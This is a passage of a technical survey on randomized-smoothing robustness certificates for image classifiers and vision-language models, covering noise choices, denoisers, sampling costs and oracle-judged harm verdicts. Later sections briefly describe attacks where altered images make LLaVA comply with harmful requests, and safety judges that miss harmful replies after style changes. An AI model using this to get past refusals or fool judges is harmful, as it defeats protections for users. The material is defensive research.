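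Yang and colleagues made that comparison. They trained separate models for each noise distribution and level, certified them with 100,000 samples at α = 0.001, and reported the best result at each radius. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| Uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
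| Uniform, with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

Stability training rewards the model for giving similar outputs on an image and its noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the gap at radius 4.0 was even wider, with 3% for Laplace noise and 18% for uniform noise without stability training.

The best shape for the noise distribution depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Uniform noise fills a cube of side 2λ around the image. Moving the cube by δ leaves behind at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume, so the share of noisy copies classified as the top class A, p_A, falls by at most that fraction. A therefore keeps its majority within an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p_A − ½). An attacker limited in ℓ1 can move the image furthest along a single axis, and a cube moved along an axis exposes only one face. Yang and colleagues proved that cube-shaped contours give the best ℓ1 radius for images whose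 top class barely has a majority, when compared among reasonable symmetric distributions whose density exceeds each level over the same volume. For ℓ2 the best contours are spheres, which Gaussian noise already has. In their tests, other spherical distributions performed about as well as Gaussian noise but no better.

The theorem covers only bare majorities, and at a 99% share uniform noise certifies a smaller radius than Gaussian or Laplace noise, as the table above shows. Uniform noise still performs best in practice because large ℓ1 radii require a lot of noise, which leaves few votes near unanimous. At a standard deviation of 3.5, several times the full range of a pixel, certifying an ℓ1 radius of 4 requires the top class to get 83% of the votes with uniform noise, 87% with Gaussian and 90% with Laplace.

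Pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1, so part of the ℓ1 ball around an image contains no valid images. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses this fact to derive larger certified ℓ1 radii without changing the classifier or the noise. Embeddings usually have no such fixed range, so the improvement does not carry over to them directly.

### An exact ℓ1 certificate without random sampling

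Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, removed the sampling error altogether. Instead of adding noise to a pixel value, their method coarsens it:

1. Draw a threshold for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least 0.5.
2. If the threshold falls between 0 and 1, it splits the range of possible values in two. Replace the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
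3. If the threshold is above 1, replace the pixel value with 0.5, which erases it.

An attack that moves one pixel value by |δᵢ| affects the result only if the threshold lands between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixel values shows that an attack δ affects the result with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same bound as for uniform noise.

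The sum is valid even if the thresholds depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore derive all of them from one random number, by adding a fixed offset for each pixel value and wrapping around at 2λ. In an 8-bit image, only 2λ × 255 choices of that number give distinct results, so the method runs the base model on every one and counts the votes exactly. At a standard deviation of 3.5, this takes about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000. The certificate has no error rate α. Because the vote shares of the top two classes are known exactly, the radius is λ(p_A − p_B), and class A does not need a majority.

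The same shortcut fails for ordinary uniform noise. For example, a base model might check whether the first pixel of a two-pixel image exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, the noise cancels out of the comparison, and smoothing does not protect the answer.

On CIFAR-10, with stability training for both methods, the deterministic method certified 36% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 27% for uniform noise. At the highest noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 for uniform noise. Levine and Feizi attribute part of the gain at high noise to the method always setting erased pixels to exactly 0.5, whereas uniform noise turns them into random numbers from a wide range, which the base model has to learn to ignore. The exact count requires inputs with a small number of possible levels, as images have, so a system would have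 to round the continuous values in an embedding first.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing is not Laplace noise

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports ℓ1 figures far above all of these. Its comparison includes the following certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent. The first three rows use models trained with noise, and the last two use a model trained without it.

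| Method | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, bound of Lecuyer and colleagues | 42.8 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 10.4 |
| Laplace noise, tight bound | 47.1 | 39.7 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
| Uniform noise | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, Laplace noise | 70.5 | 63.1 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, uniform noise | 71.6 | 66.3 | 54.6 | 49.9 |

The first three rows agree with the theory and with the results of 2020. The last two come from a different kind of calculation. The "Laplace bridge" in the name is a formula that replaces one probability distribution with another that is easier to handle, and the main version of the method assumes Gaussian noise. It works as follows:

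1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its internal features respond to tiny changes in each pixel value.
2. Assume that the features respond to the noise in the same proportion, however large the noise is. Together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores.
3. Use the Laplace bridge to convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities.
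4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often class A comes first, compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound L, and put L into the usual radius formula.

This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 for ordinary sampling. But the radius theorem requires a lower bound on the share of noisy images that the base model labels A, and the method never runs the base model on a noisy image. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. With more draws, L would converge to the Dirichlet share, which may be well above the true share.

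The second step is the weakest because a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 194. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the third step, assuming that the class scores vary little, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and they do not subtract it from L. They also leave the error of the linear approximation out of the radius.

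One might try to save the certificate by treating the approximate calculation as the smoothed model. That does not work, because the theorem compares one fixed base model at two nearby images, and this method builds a new linear approximation at each image. (The anisotropic method of 2022 has a similar problem. A second network chooses the noise for each image, so an altered image gets different noise, and the radius does not account for the difference.)

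The paper's ℓ2 results suggest that the error is large. With σ = 0.5 and networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certifies the correct class for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certifies it for 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. With 100,000 samples, ordinary sampling measures a vote share to within about half a percentage point. If both methods used the same network, as the experimental set-up indicates for CIFAR-10, then on roughly three quarters of the images Laplace-bridged smoothing's supposed lower bound on p_A is above one half even though the true share is not.

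These figures are therefore estimates, not certificates. The ℓ1 rows have even less support, since Lin and colleagues say their theory covers only Gaussian noise and leave other distributions to future work. A sound certificate would require proving a bound on the linearization error and subtracting it from L before computing the radius.

### Matching the noise to the change

An ℓ1 certificate is more useful than an ℓ2 certificate only against attacks that change very few values. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 25% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0, and the Gaussian models of Cohen and colleagues certified 29% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. An attack that changes *k* pixel values by the same amount *t* has an ℓ1 size of *kt* and an ℓ2 size of √*k*·*t*, so at these radii the uniform certificate allows a larger *t* only when *k* is 7 or less. Most attacks on vision-language models alter nearly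 every pixel slightly, so Gaussian noise is the sensible default for images. No known noise gives a large ℓ∞ radius for inputs with as many dimensions as an image. Neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ2 norm suits text, where an attacker replaces whole words.

In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and λ is the scale of each of the other distributions as defined above.

| Noise | Norm | Certified radius | Kind of change it suits |
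|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ2 | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | Small changes spread over many pixel values or embedding coordinates |
| Laplace | ℓ1 | −λ log(2(1 − p_A)) | A large change to one or two values, when the vote is nearly unanimous |
| Uniform | ℓ1 | 2λ(p_A − ½) | Large changes to a handful of values, when the vote is less clear |
| Random thresholds, counted exactly | ℓ1 | λ(p_A − p_B) | The same changes in 8-bit images, when the certificate must have no sampling error |

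## Making a pretrained model work under noise, and paying for the samples

The radius theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the model gives the same answer on most noisy copies of an image. Models trained on clean images rarely do. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50 without preparing it for noise. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0. The smoothed model that reached 4% classified only 12% of images correctly even without an attack.

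The most direct remedy is to train the whole network on noisy labelled images, as Cohen and colleagues did. In the 2020 comparison, this raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 52%. Doing so for a model like CLIP would mean repeating pretraining on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. Few users can afford that, and users of a commercial API cannot change the weights at all. Cheaper remedies leave most or all of the model unchanged.

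### A denoiser in front of a frozen model

Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a second network, the denoiser, and the classifier labels the result. The theorem applies with the two networks together as the base model, so the certificate needs no new proof.

Some earlier defences also cleaned images before classifying them, but they tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, the votes spread across more classes and the radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid.

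Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two objectives, neither of which needs human labels. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, and the second minimises the classifier's error on the denoised image, using its own label for the clean image as the correct answer. The second objective leaves odd artefacts in the images but gives higher certified accuracy. It also requires the classifier's gradients, so for models behind an API they trained the denoiser on other public classifiers, which lowered certified accuracy by only about two percentage points. They also certified four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Amazon's, using 100 noisy copies per image. With that few samples at σ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.375.

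These denoisers had to be trained separately for each noise level, and on ImageNet their results stayed far below those of noise training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) overcame both problems with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. The method needed no further training because a public diffusion model can already remove noise at many levels.

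The one adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. At step *t*, a diffusion model expects an image of the form √α_t·*x* + √(1 − α_t)·*noise*, where α_t falls as *t* rises. (This α_t has nothing to do with the error rate α.) Smoothing produces *x* + σ·*noise*. Multiplying that by √α_t gives the expected form if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

For σ = 1, this means choosing the step where α_t = 1/2. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius.

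They then run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. The usual process of many small steps gives sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at every step and generates details that may belong to another class. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The first four rows come from Salman and colleagues.

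| Base model | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no preparation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| ResNet-50, denoiser trained on this classifier | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on noisy images | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| BEiT-large, diffusion denoiser | 71 | 54 | 38 |

Part of the gain in the last row comes from the classifier, since BEiT-large is a much stronger model than ResNet-50 and learned from more data. In a CIFAR-10 test where both classifiers used the same diffusion denoiser, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 56% at radius 0.5, and one pretrained on a larger collection reached 63%. Fine-tuning the first network on denoised images raised its accuracy to 64%, probably because denoised images differ slightly from the clean ones it had learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate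 Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch.

The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3.0, the diffusion denoiser reached 13%, compared with 23% for the best noise-trained model in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the denoiser fills in content from the wrong class. Fine-tuning seems to help most under heavy noise, where *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports its largest gains over earlier denoised smoothing. The method updates 1% of the classifier's parameters, and its reported certified accuracy is higher at every radius. For image encoders, Xia and colleagues use an add-on module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster.

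### Training a small part of the model

Another approach is to train the model to classify noisy images directly. Fu and Wang (2024) do this in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Their best method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has rank 2. They apply it to the attention layers of a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights and train on labelled images with added Gaussian noise. LoRA trains about 81,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the total.

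On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Fu and Wang report a certified accuracy of 61% for LoRA and 62% for fine-tuning every weight. They compare the 61% with the diffusion denoiser's 71%, but the two figures measure different things. Their table sorts their own results by noise level and results copied from other papers by certified radius, so the 71% is the accuracy at radius 0.5, while the 61% appears to be the accuracy at radius 0.

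If so, the fair comparison is at radius 0 with the same σ:

| Method | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 77 | 60 |
| LoRA | 61 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 57 | 44 |

LoRA then gives about the same accuracy as noise training did on an older network, using a tiny fraction of the training compute. It trails the diffusion denoiser by 16 to 21 points. The same mix-up inflates the claimed lead of more than 20 points on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0, LoRA reaches 98%, while a diffusion denoiser with a fine-tuned classifier reaches 91%.

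Fu and Wang also offer a version for models behind an API. It uses a trained network to generate a pattern from the image, adds the pattern to the image, and then adds Gaussian noise. This order weakens the guarantee because an attacker who changes the image also changes the pattern. The certified radius therefore applies to changes in the image plus its pattern. Converting it to a radius for the original image would require a bound on how much the pattern can change when the image changes.

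### Learned prompts for medical models

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) adapts CLIP-style medical models. It keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words around the class name in each class's prompt with five trainable vectors. The new prompts move the boundaries between classes but leave the image embeddings unchanged, so they can help only if the embeddings of noisy images still differ from class to class.

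Training uses 16 labelled images per class with several levels of noise, so one set of prompts works for every σ. Training took 40 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with almost nine hours for a custom denoiser. Certifying an image with 10,000 samples took 1.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds with the custom denoiser and 4 minutes 40 seconds with a diffusion model.

The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, for PLIP, a model for microscope images of tissue, on a dataset with nine tissue classes.

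| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompts learned on clean images | 56.0 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Custom denoiser | 39.2 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Prompts learned on noisy images | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| The same, tuned again on each test image | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

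Prompts learned on clean images do worse than handwritten ones at radius 0.5, so the gain there comes from training with noise. The repeated 11.0% is about one in nine, the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every image.

The figures in the last row are not certificates, although they are the best in the table. For each test image, the method makes 100 noisy copies, adjusts the prompts to make the average prediction more confident, and then computes the radius with the adjusted prompts. The base model therefore changes with the image, as in Laplace-bridged smoothing, so the radius theorem does not apply. The adjustment also tends to increase the vote for whichever class is already ahead, so the radii may be far too large. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that such adaptive methods are hard to analyse rigorously, and uses a separate proof based on differential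 privacy to cover adaptation at test time. The certified result at radius 0.5 is therefore 52.2%, obtained with fixed prompts.

Results on chest X-rays are much weaker. On a two-class COVID dataset, the fixed prompts reached 47.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. That is well above the diffusion denoiser's 6%, but always answering with the more common class would score at least 50% at any radius.

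### Certifying a new prompt from stored embeddings

Once a model copes with noise, the remaining problem is the time needed to run all the samples. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image for the original procedure on one consumer GPU, and lists three ways to reduce this time: stopping early, using fewer samples for easy images, and reusing work from related classifiers.

The third approach suits CLIP because users can define new classes or reword the prompt at any time. Each new prompt creates a new classifier, which would normally need its own 100,000 runs per image. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Open Vocabulary Certification, a method that avoids most of these runs.

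Their first version treats the new prompt as a small change to a classifier they have already certified:

1. Run the new classifier on 10,000 of the noisy copies used for the old prompts.
2. Find the old prompt whose predictions agree with the new ones most often.
3. If the two disagree on less than 1% of the copies, compute an upper bound ζ on their true rate of disagreement.
4. Subtract ζ from the old lower bound on p_A and compute the radius from the result. If no old prompt agrees well enough, certify from scratch.

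For example, if the old bound is 0.90 and ζ is 0.01, the new bound is 0.89. At σ = 0.25, the radius falls only from 0.32 to 0.31. The comparison has to use predictions rather than text embeddings, because prompts with almost identical embeddings often had very different values of p_A.

This version saves little. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of ImageNet images had an old prompt that agreed closely enough. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, certification was 1.68 times as fast at σ = 0.12 and slightly slower than the standard procedure at σ = 1.0. The procedure uses the same samples to pick the closest of 70 old prompts and to bound the disagreement, so its error rate should allow for 70 candidates, though that correction would reduce the radius only slightly.

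The large speed-up comes from reusing the image embeddings, which do not depend on the prompt. Nirala and colleagues store the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, then load them for each new prompt and compute their similarities to the new text embeddings. The radius is exactly what the full procedure would give with the same noise. Time per image fell from 67 seconds to 1.44, a 46-fold speed-up. Larger encoders gain more, because they slow down the full procedure while loading the embeddings takes about as long as before. The speed-up was 286-fold for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and about 1,000-fold for the largest ResNet version.

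The first certificate for each image still requires the full number of samples. The method therefore suits a fixed collection of images that users query with changing labels, but it doesn't help a service that constantly receives new images. It also needs 205 MB of storage for each image at each noise level.

To save space, a third version stores only the mean and covariance of the embeddings (8.4 MB) and draws new samples from a normal distribution with those parameters. This raises the speed-up from 46-fold to 137-fold, but the resulting radius is no longer certified, because the embeddings of noisy images may not follow a normal distribution. In tests, the method sometimes gave a radius larger than the certified one. Reducing the estimated p_A by 1% almost always prevented this on the images tested, but without a bound on the approximation error, the radius is still only an estimate.

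All these radii measure distance after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides each colour channel by about 0.27. A radius of 0.5 on that scale is about 0.13 in pixel values between 0 and 1. Nirala and colleagues found that CLIP certifies very little when they add the noise to the original pixels, so CLIP still needs one of the remedies above, even with the speed-up.

### How much radius a smaller sample keeps

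Models that generate text cannot use stored embeddings in this way because the reply depends on the image and prompt together. The practical choice is to take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis and colleagues derive how much smaller the radius will be.

With *n* samples, the lower bound L lies about *z*·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/*n*) below the true share, where *z* = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2). Substituting this into the radius formula gives a relative loss proportional to *z*/√*n*. The multiplier depends on p_A, but Seferis and colleagues treat it as a constant 1.64 when p_A is above 0.7. If nearly all inputs meet that condition, then

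average radius with *n* samples ≈ (1 − 1.64·*z*/√*n*) × average radius with unlimited samples

For α = 0.001, *z* is 3.29, which gives:

- *n* = 100: 1 − 0.54 = 0.46
- *n* = 1,000: 1 − 0.17 = 0.83
- *n* = 10,000: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The multiplier varies more than the derivation suggests. Computed from the exact normal curve, it is 5.0 at p_A = 0.6, 2.5 at 0.7, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99. For inputs with a narrow majority, the law therefore greatly overstates how much of the radius a small sample keeps. The law is used to plan the sample size, and a poor prediction cannot make the certificate invalid because the certificate uses the exact bound L.

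Seferis and colleagues tested the law on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with σ = 0.5. They paired an image with each harmful request in a set and used a second model to classify the replies as harmful or harmless. On average, the radius with 100 samples was about half the radius with 10,000 and 60% of the radius with 1,000. The law predicts 49% and 55%. Going from 10,000 samples to 100 reduced certified accuracy by about 15%, a smaller drop than in the radius.

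LLaVA needed no denoiser or tuning for this test, probably because the harmful request is in the text and the model can refuse it without recognising anything in the noisy image. Answering a question about what the image shows would depend on the pixels, so p_A should again be low for a model not adapted to noise.

The noisy copies do not depend on each other, so a server can process many of them at once. On four A100 GPUs, certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 samples, 2.8 seconds for 100 and about 38 seconds for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples takes about 14 times as long and, by the scaling law, increases the average radius by 80%. A busy service would save less time by processing copies together, because it already fills its batches with requests from other users.

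A small first run can show whether the larger one is worthwhile. LLaVA gave mostly harmful replies to one of the harmful requests under noise, and a few samples were enough to predict that certification would fail. If the first run looks promising, the second should use fresh samples so that its error rate stays at α.

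## Certifying free-text answers and robot actions

A vision-language model that replies in sentences rarely writes the same sentence twice, so its replies to noisy copies of an image may all differ, leaving no answer with a majority of the votes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and replies of up to 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers. The replies therefore have to be sorted into a few classes before the vote.

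### Three ways to turn replies into classes

Seferis and colleagues propose three ways to do this, all with a fixed prompt and Gaussian noise in the image.

In the simplest approach, a second model, the oracle, labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the smoothed model returns the majority label. This suits a model that should keep refusing a harmful request however an attacker alters the image within the radius. The drawback is that the smoothed model returns a label instead of text.

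The second way applies to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot commands. If the commands come from a fixed list, each command is a class and the radius theorem applies unchanged. Seferis and colleagues give the example of the Stretch 3 service robot, with commands such as driving forward, opening the gripper or raising the arm, at a slow or fast speed. The oracle only has to correct typing errors in the model's output.

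Multiple-choice questions work the same way. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its smoothed version counts only the final answers, so the reasoning can differ between noisy copies. The paper describes this procedure but reports no certified results, and it says the procedure takes a lot of computation for large models.

Open questions have no fixed list of answers, so the oracle groups replies that have the same meaning and treats each group as a class.

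### Grouping replies by meaning

The grouping algorithm keeps a list of distinct answers, each with a vote count. It compares every new reply with the listed answers. If the oracle judges that one has the same meaning, that answer gains a vote. Otherwise, the reply joins the list with one vote. At the end, the algorithm returns the answer with the most votes.

Suppose an image shows an animal on a road at dusk and the prompt asks what it is. Eight noisy copies might give these replies:

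| | Reply | Oracle's judgement | Votes for "A dog" | Votes for "A fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog. | New answer | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | There is a dog on the road. | Same as "A dog" | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | A fox. | New answer | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A dog or a fox. | Same as "A dog" | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | It's a dog. | Same as "A dog" | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | This looks like a fox. | Same as "A fox" | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | Either a dog or a fox. | Same as "A dog" | 5 | 2 |
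| 8 | I can see a fox. | Same as "A fox" | 5 | 3 |

The algorithm returns "A dog" with five of the eight votes. Eight votes are too few for a certificate at α = 0.001, which requires at least ten even if they all agree. If the same proportion of 1,000 copies gave "A dog", the radius at σ = 0.5 would be about 0.10.

#### The order of the replies

Replies 4 and 7 are a problem because an oracle that equates "A dog or a fox" with "A dog" would probably equate it with "A fox" too. If reply 3 had come first, and the algorithm took the first match on its list, both hedged replies would have gone to the fox, which would have won by five votes to three. If a hedged reply had come first, all eight replies would have ended up in one group.

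*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers in the same way to measure how unsure a language model is. It acknowledges that judged equivalence is not transitive and that the groups can depend on the order of the answers, but reports no noticeable problem in practice. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested the effect of order on generated computer programs by shuffling ten programs per problem ten times and recomputing its uncertainty scores. The correlation between shuffles was above 0.94 in ten of twelve settings and above 0.82 in the other two.

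That is reassuring for an average over many problems, but a certificate applies to a single input. The radius theorem also requires a fixed function that assigns each reply to a class independently of the other sampled replies, and a list built during sampling is not such a function.

Sampling in two stages fixes this. The first sample is used to build the list and pick the leading answer, here "A dog". For each reply in a second, fresh sample, the oracle decides only whether it means the same as that answer. Each vote is now yes or no, so the order no longer matters and the theorem applies. It guarantees that for every image within the radius, more than half of the noisy copies produce a reply that the oracle equates with "A dog". A deployed system has to keep using that fixed reference answer, because the proof does not cover a system that builds a new list for each image.

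The second sample also removes a statistical flaw. The algorithm of Seferis and colleagues uses the same votes to pick the winner and to bound its share, which can push the error rate above α, as it does for ordinary classes. *SafeMed-R1* avoids this by drawing a separate sample for each step. Harm verdicts don't require the first sample, because the user can decide in advance to certify only the class "harmless".

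#### How well models recognise equivalent answers

Grouping answers depends on a reliable test of equivalence. *Semantic Uncertainty* treats two answers as equivalent if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. This test agreed with human labels on 92.7% and 95.3% of samples from two question-answering datasets. Agreement fell to 61% at a high sampling temperature, where many answers were nonsense. Heavy image noise could have a similar effect if it makes the multimodal model's replies incoherent.

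More recent results are less favourable. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, evaluated common equivalence tests on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Language-inference models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

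Splitting equivalent answers takes votes from the winner, so the radius shrinks or the procedure abstains, but the guarantee stays true. Merging contradictory answers adds votes to the winner, so the certificate permits the change the user wanted to rule out. An oracle for certification should therefore be strict about which answers it treats as equivalent, even if the procedure then abstains more often.

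### When the oracle makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues prove two theorems about imperfect oracles, both for two classes. Let *p* be the true share of harmless replies and *q* the share that the oracle labels harmless. If the oracle is wrong with probability ε on either kind of reply, then

*q* = *p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε

The first term is the harmless replies that the oracle labels correctly, and the second is the harmful ones that it lets through. Solving for *p* gives

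*p* = (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Putting the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on *q* into this formula gives a lower bound on *p*. For example, *q* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 give *p* = 0.944. The correction raises the share because random errors in both directions move any majority closer to one half.

The second theorem follows from this. When *q* is above one half, the corrected share increases with ε, so its smallest value is *q*, at ε = 0. Seferis and colleagues conclude that *q* is a safe lower bound on *p* even if all we know about ε is that it is below one half.

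#### One-sided errors break the safe bound

The algebra is correct, but it assumes the oracle makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If an oracle never flags a harmless reply but passes 20% of the harmful ones, then *q* = *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and an observed *q* of 0.9 means *p* is only 0.875. At σ = 0.5, the claimed radius is 0.64 and the justified one is 0.58.

This oracle labels 97.5% of the replies correctly, so the problem can occur even when overall accuracy is high. The symmetric formula with ε = 0.2 would give an impossible value, *p* = 1.17. An oracle with symmetric errors at that rate could never label more than 80% of replies harmless.

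A general formula has long been available from the statistics of medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Write *a* for the share of harmful replies that the oracle passes and *b* for the share of harmless replies that it flags. Then

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

The oracle overstates the harmless share whenever *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). With equal error rates, this threshold is one half, so *q* does not overstate any true majority. In Lee and colleagues' example, the rates are 30% and 10%, which raises the threshold to 75%. Such an oracle would label most replies harmless even if only 34% were. The certificate would then be wrong about both the majority and the radius.

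#### Which way real oracles err

The evidence on the direction of errors is mixed. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, compared its judge with human labels on 500 samples. The judge flagged 43 safe replies as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 false alarms were refusals followed by harmless remarks on the same topic. With errors like these, *q* understates the harmless share and the second theorem's conclusion holds, although its assumption does not.

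Other judges mistake harmful replies for safe ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the replies raised the miss rate of common safety judges by up to 0.24. Some judges passed every harmful reply when the replies were altered to deceive them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that ε is below one half. It compared four safety judges with human labels on replies that four models gave under several attacks, and found that the judges did little better than chance on average. The sample was harder than ordinary use because people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful. The result therefore shows that a judge can be close to guessing on the replies that matter most for a safety certificate, but it does not give a judge's error rate over all replies.

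Any benchmark's error rate is also an average, but the formula uses the miss rate for replies to one particular image and prompt. The harmful replies among them may all resemble each other. If they share a reassuring disclaimer that the oracle always accepts, the miss rate for that image and prompt is 100%, whatever the benchmark average.

#### A bound that needs only the miss rate

A guarantee about true harmlessness doesn't require assuming symmetry. If the oracle catches at least a share 1 − *a* of the harmful replies, the share of replies it flags is at least 1 − *a* times the harmful share. The harmful share is therefore at most (1 − *q*)/(1 − *a*). With 10% of replies flagged and at least 80% of harmful replies caught, the harmful share is at most 12.5%, so the harmless share is at least 0.875, as above. False alarms can only make this bound more conservative. The same reasoning applies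 to groups of answers, where *a* is the share of non-equivalent replies that the oracle wrongly accepts.

The miss rate has to be estimated from human labels, with its own upper confidence bound and its own share of α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's output hold for another's. For smoothing, the labelled replies should come from the same model, on noisy images at the same σ. Labelling harmful replies to the particular prompt would be better, though a safe model may produce too few of them to estimate the miss rate.

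### What holds however bad the oracle is

Part of the guarantee needs no assumption about errors. The vision-language model and the oracle can together serve as the base model, just as a denoiser and a classifier can. This combined model takes an image and returns a verdict. If *q* is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.5, no image change of ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter its majority verdict. This holds even if the oracle is biased, random or mostly wrong, as long as nobody changes the oracle or its instructions.

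That is the claim to make when the error rates are unknown. It may be enough for a service that already uses the same oracle to decide which replies reach users. Attacks within the radius then cannot turn a blocked request into an accepted one, although the oracle can still make its ordinary mistakes.

Even with a perfect oracle, the certificate covers the majority verdict and guarantees little about any individual reply. Suppose 99% of the replies to noisy copies are harmless at σ = 0.5. The certified radius is 1.16, but an attack of length 0.5 could raise the harmful share from 1% to about 9%. A system that sends the user the reply to a single noisy copy would send harmful replies at that rate. To keep the harmful share below 1% at every image within a radius of 0.38, the share at the received image must be 0.1% or less. Alternatively, the system can send only replies that the oracle has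 individually approved, and refuse if the majority verdict is "harmful".

### LLaVA and a set of harmful requests

Seferis and colleagues tested their scaling law on LLaVA by certifying harm verdicts for a published set of 40 harmful requests, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. In the original attack, a model refuses a request that comes with an ordinary image but complies when an attacker has altered the image, which need not be related to the request. They defended the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 and used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the oracle. Both are open models from 2024.

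Most of the requests received a certificate, and the average radius with 10,000 samples was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. The scaling law also held with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, and with images chosen to match the topic of each request. Llama 3.2, a model with stronger safety training, gave harmless replies to an even larger share of noisy copies.

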